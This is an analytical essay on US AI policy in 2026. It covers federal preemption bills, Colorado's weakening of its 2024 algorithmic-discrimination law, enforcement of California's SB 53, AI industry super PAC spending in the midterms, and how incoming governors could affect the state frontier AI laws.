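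Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a federal bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not have needed a license. The FRONTIER Act is stricter on both points, since it would license verifiers and let the secretary of commerce act before a court had ruled. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, though the company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had supported the frontier laws in California and Illinois, so a company that supports a state law will not necessarily defend it against preemption.

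In November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

The new majorities make another broad moratorium very unlikely. The 2025 version failed even when Republicans controlled both chambers. Democratic leaders will now decide which bills reach the floor and control the budget process that Republicans used to avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement.

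But Democrats cannot easily pass a law that only protects the states, because Trump will remain president and could veto a bill that sets a federal floor and leaves stricter state laws in place. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. As in bargaining with governors, any bill has to be better than the present situation for both Trump and the Democratic majorities. Many Democrats can tolerate the present situation because the state laws are already in force or about to take effect, so they can demand strong federal rules before they give up the state ones.

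A bill like the FRONTIER Act is the most likely way for Congress to displace the state frontier laws, because it offers something to both sides. Companies would get one set of rules on catastrophic risk, and Democrats would get audits and emergency powers that most states have not managed to pass. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have little time left to pass it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will die, and they will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control. New York's amended law and the first parts of Illinois's will take effect on January 1.

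## Whether states will weaken their own frontier AI laws

Even if Congress never acts, the legislatures that passed the frontier laws can weaken or repeal them. Colorado weakened another kind of AI law, the country's first comprehensive law against algorithmic discrimination, which it passed in 2024. Legislators postponed that law in 2025 and replaced it with a much weaker one in 2026, before companies had to comply.

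### Colorado's AI Act of 2024

The act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or strongly influence decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Courts would have presumed they had taken that care if they followed certain steps, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A deployer such as a large employer would have had to run a risk management program, assess the impact of each system and review the system every year. It would also have had to tell people when a system played a part in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal. A company that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

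All nine of the bill's sponsors were Democrats. According to LegiScan, the House passed it 41–22 on May 8, 2024, with Democrats voting 39–6 and Republicans 2–16, a 76-point gap in support between the parties. The Senate passed the final version 28–7 the same day, with one Democrat and six Republicans opposed, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Republicans held 12 of the 35 seats, so half of them voted yes, and the gap was 46 points.

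The main sponsor of Colorado's bill, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with Connecticut's James Maroney on identical bills that other states could copy. When Lamont threatened to veto Connecticut's bill, Rodriguez had to either drop his own or let Colorado go first without Connecticut. Polis's administration urged him to set up a task force instead, but he went ahead with the bill.

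Some of the criticism came from outside business. The attorney general's office testified that the bill had too few guardrails. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, also testified against the bill, according to the legislature's hearing summary. Two years later, however, the federation objected to losing many of the bill's protections.

### Polis's reservations

Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that some technology companies and trade groups asked Polis to veto the bill. He signed it on May 17 "with reservations." In a letter to legislators, he called the bill a "complex compliance regime" and worried that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. He hoped the act would prompt a national discussion, and asked legislators to amend it if no federal law replaced it.

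Business groups representing thousands of Colorado companies took up the invitation a week later. In AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), they complained that legislators had left most of their concerns "unaddressed."

On June 13, less than a month after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in a letter to revise the act. They wrote that local businesses feared "prohibitively high costs," job losses and trouble raising money (State of Colorado, 2024). They wanted to narrow the definition of AI, shift duties from small deployers to developers, and have the attorney general investigate complaints afterward instead of requiring companies to disclose risks in advance. They also said they were open to delaying the law.

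Polis wanted much the same thing from Colorado's legislators that Hochul later wanted from New York's, but he had less bargaining power because he signed the bill before they had agreed to changes. Hochul got her changes within about three months of signing the RAISE Act, while Polis waited two years.

### The delay of 2025

Efforts to amend or postpone the act failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis then put the act on the agenda of a special session in August, which he called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap.

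After four days of talks, Democratic leaders thought they had a deal. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that it collapsed the next morning, mainly over how far developers and deployers should be liable when their systems discriminate. Rodriguez blamed "big tech" and said other businesses, consumer advocates, unions and educators had agreed. According to the Kiowa County Press, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the deal "fell short."

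Rodriguez probably overstated how united everyone else was. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported that leaders from both business and technology companies had opposed the deal. The outlet has ties to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a party to the dispute, but its account is not favorable to the chamber's side. The chamber's president also thanked Rodriguez for postponing the law "instead of pushing bad policy" through the session.

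With no deal, Rodriguez reduced his bill to a delay of the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, the result Polis and technology leaders had hoped for. Representative Brianna Titone, a Democrat who had led the bill with him, withdrew as a sponsor because she objected to "kicking the can down the road," The Colorado Sun reported. The Senate passed the delay 32–2 and the House 48–14, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025).

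### The lawsuit

In April 2026 Musk's xAI sued to block the act as unconstitutional. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, and by exempting some forms of discrimination meant to increase diversity.

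Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for now. The company can ask for an injunction within 28 days after the state finishes its rules for the 2024 act or any law that replaces it, The Gazette (2026) reported.

xAI's lawsuit probably did little to shape the rewrite of Colorado's 2024 AI law. A working group that Polis had appointed on the chamber's recommendation published a draft in March, before xAI sued. The bill that legislators passed in May was almost identical, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The lawsuit may have made legislators more willing to accept the draft. Rodriguez told a committee that the bill responded to the Trump administration's decision to "go a different direction on regulating AI," but he mostly blamed companies' heavy spending on lobbying.

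### What the 2026 rewrite removed

Legislators introduced the new bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The table compares it with the 2024 act, using the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None, but existing discrimination laws still apply |
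| Impact assessments, risk programs and yearly reviews | Expected of deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice to consumers | Yes | Yes, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Correction of wrong data and human review | Yes | Yes |
| Record-keeping | Not in the official summary | At least three years |
| Time to fix a violation before the state sues | No fixed period | 60 days, until 2030 |
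| Start date | February 1, 2026, later June 30 | January 1, 2027 |

The 2026 act kept most of the 2024 act's rights for individuals but removed the duties most likely to uncover a pattern of discrimination. For example, the 2024 act would have required a large landlord that uses software to score rental applicants to check the scores for discrimination without waiting for a complaint. Under the 2026 act, the landlord has to tell applicants about the software and explain the software's role to those who are rejected. A rejected applicant can correct a wrong salary figure or ask for a person to review the decision. But if the software gives every applicant from one ethnic group a slightly lower score, no single applicant's file will reveal it.

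The chamber and the Colorado Technology Association backed the new bill, as did the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. The AFL-CIO was more reluctant. Its executive director said the bill "may be the best we can do right now" but should not be a model for other states. The federation asked legislators to remove companies' right to fix violations before the state sues. The sponsors refused, though they had already shortened the period for fixing violations from the 90 days in the working group's draft and added the 2030 expiry date.

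The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted yes because he thought some regulation was better than none. He wants to let consumers sue and promised to bring the issue back in 2027. Even Rodriguez said he was unhappy with his own bill.

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | 28–7 | 41–22 |
| 2025 delay | 32–2 | 48–14 |
| 2026 rewrite | 34–1 | 57–6 |

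Support from both parties grew each time legislators postponed or weakened the law. In the House, the gap in support between the parties fell from 76 percentage points to at most 30, since no more than six of the 22 Republicans voted against the rewrite. A large cross-party coalition can therefore form to weaken an AI law as easily as to pass one. Legislators weakened the act even though Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout.

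### How far the precedent carries

The frontier laws differ from Colorado's SB 24-205 most in whom they cover. The Colorado act would have applied to companies in almost any industry that used AI for important decisions. Every legislator had such employers in their district, and many of them had never thought of themselves as AI companies. The frontier laws place their main duties on a few very large developers. A bakery or a hospital has no compliance costs under SB 53, so it has no reason to ask a legislator to repeal the law.

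Having few companies can also help an industry, because a few rich companies organize more easily than thousands of small ones. Frontier developers can afford as much lobbying as they want. But they are divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 315. In Colorado, the large technology companies objected mainly to liability, and none of the three frontier laws makes developers compensate people harmed by a model's mistakes.

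The timing of the costs also differs. Colorado companies had 21 months between the signing and the original start date to worry about the cost of programs that most of them did not yet have. The largest frontier developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, so opponents had little time to campaign for a delay.

Illinois's yearly audit requirement looks more like the Colorado case. It is the most demanding duty in any of the three laws and does not begin until 2028, almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the bill. Legislators will hold at least one regular session before then. If there are few qualified auditors by late 2027, developers will have a practical reason to ask for a delay, which would give them another session in which to seek a rewrite. New York's law is less likely to be weakened because Hochul's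 changes already removed what developers disliked most.

The Justice Department's argument against Colorado does not carry over to the frontier laws, because it concerns race and sex, which those laws don't mention. Brennen describes 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, but also notes that Democratic states were slowly adding frontier laws. States have therefore not retreated from AI regulation in general.

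### Whether light duties achieve anything

Developers' support makes states less likely to weaken their frontier AI laws, but it may also be a sign that the laws do little. If a company already publishes a safety plan, a law requiring one changes its behavior only if it would otherwise have dropped or ignored the plan.

Little public evidence exists about SB 53's first year, partly because the law exempts the incident reports that companies send to the state's Office of Emergency Services from public-records requests. The office's first anonymized summary of those reports is not due until 2027. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and no fine or lawsuit under the law has been widely reported.

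An early dispute shows why enforcement may be difficult. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that the company's safety plan required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this and said the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published safety plans, but they write those plans themselves and can word them loosely. In a case like this, the attorney general would have to prove that the company broke an ambiguous commitment.

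Still, the complaint was possible only because the plan was public and the law made it binding. Before 2026, an outside group could have accused OpenAI of hypocrisy but not of breaking a state law. SB 53 may also discourage companies from quietly weakening their plans when a competitor gets ahead. That would be valuable, but it is hard for outsiders to tell when a company has decided against weakening its plan.

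The best evidence that SB 53 was not enough comes from Newsom himself, who ordered state agencies to develop tougher safety rules less than nine months after it took effect. In November his office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He would have had little reason to add more duties so soon if he had been satisfied with the existing ones.

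### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, tried to influence who will make AI law. Leading the Future, which opposes state regulation, drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that its side aimed to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promoted them. Public First supports AI safety rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its network in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both backed Illinois's law, thus had ties to opposite sides of the campaign.

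The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an Intercept analysis of federal records. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor. In June, Bores lost the Democratic nomination for a US House seat in Manhattan to Micah Lasher.

The result doesn't prove that spending against Bores caused his defeat, because the total includes spending on his behalf and Lasher had the advantage of being a former aide to Jerrold Nadler, the retiring member who held the seat. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Legislators elsewhere could still reasonably conclude that writing an AI safety law is dangerous for anyone who wants higher office. His defeat did not obviously deter California legislators, who passed SB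 947 and strict rules on children's chatbots about two months later.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, spending $7.4 million by October 26 although its network reported $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the committees changed tactics after a "bipartisan backlash." Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

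*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November, as did the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost whatever their views on AI. Public First therefore overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

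These were mostly federal races, but state legislators will decide whether to weaken the state laws. A state legislative seat usually costs far less to contest than a seat in Congress. The $21.3 million the networks spent on Bores would pay for $200,000 of advertising in each of 106 legislative districts. If Leading the Future saves much of its cash for state races, it could put more pressure on the frontier laws' supporters in 2028 than it did in 2026. But voters seem to dislike the industry enough that its open support could hurt a candidate.

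### Governors from January 2027

The four states' governors can veto a bill that weakens an AI law, or ask for one as Polis did.

In California, Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, is due to replace Newsom, who could not run again. During the campaign, Becerra and his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, agreed that AI safety was important, but neither would commit to the approach in Newsom's September order, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). That leaves Becerra free to keep the order, replace it or let it lapse. His position is weaker evidence of what will happen to SB 53, which he can't change alone.

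Hochul will still be governor of New York. When she vetoed the accuracy-warning bill, she wrote that she favors some guardrails but not rules that treat all AI systems alike. Most of the amended RAISE Act is her own text, so she has little reason to reopen it and probably does not want to strengthen it much. The loss of Bores, who gave up his Assembly seat to run for Congress, may be a bigger problem for the act's supporters than Hochul is.

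In Illinois, Pritzker sought a third term. He has signed the strictest of the three frontier laws and the ban on discriminatory AI in employment, and nothing in his record suggests he wants to weaken either. A delay to the audits would be the first real test of how firmly he supports them.

Colorado faces the largest change. Term limits force out Polis, who did more than anyone else in the state to slow AI regulation, and Weiser's second term as attorney general is also ending. The state must finish its main rules for SB 26-189 by January 1, and xAI then has 28 days to return to court. xAI's challenge could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Their successors may therefore have to decide how hard to defend the law almost as soon as they take office, while Mabrey presses the legislature to strengthen it.

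### Newsom's September 2026 order

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he acted amid alarm over AI systems going out of control, and his order revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years before. According to the Daily Bruin's *California’s AI regulations could shift with November governor’s race, experts say* (2026), his three previous AI orders, which began in 2023, had directed agencies to study the technology and its economic effects. In the new order, he went further and asked for rules.

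At the start of December, Newsom was planning another order to prepare the state for tougher regulation, so that agencies could carry out new AI safety laws faster once the legislature passed them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). The plan implies that the strongest measures still need legislation. A governor can tell state agencies what to work on but generally cannot create new duties or fines for private companies unless a statute already gives the state that power.

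An executive order is much easier to undo than a statute. Becerra could cancel Newsom's orders on his first day, or leave them in place and give the agencies no staff or deadlines. To repeal SB 53, he would need both chambers to pass a bill, with public hearings and recorded votes. Formal regulations fall between the two. If an agency adopts a rule under powers the legislature has given it, a new governor usually has to go through another public rulemaking to remove it.

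Newsom's order could outlast his term in another way. The expert group he appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had no regulatory power, but its report became the basis for SB 53. If the agencies produce detailed standards before Becerra decides what to do with them, a legislator can put those standards in a 2027 bill, which Becerra will have to sign, veto or negotiate.
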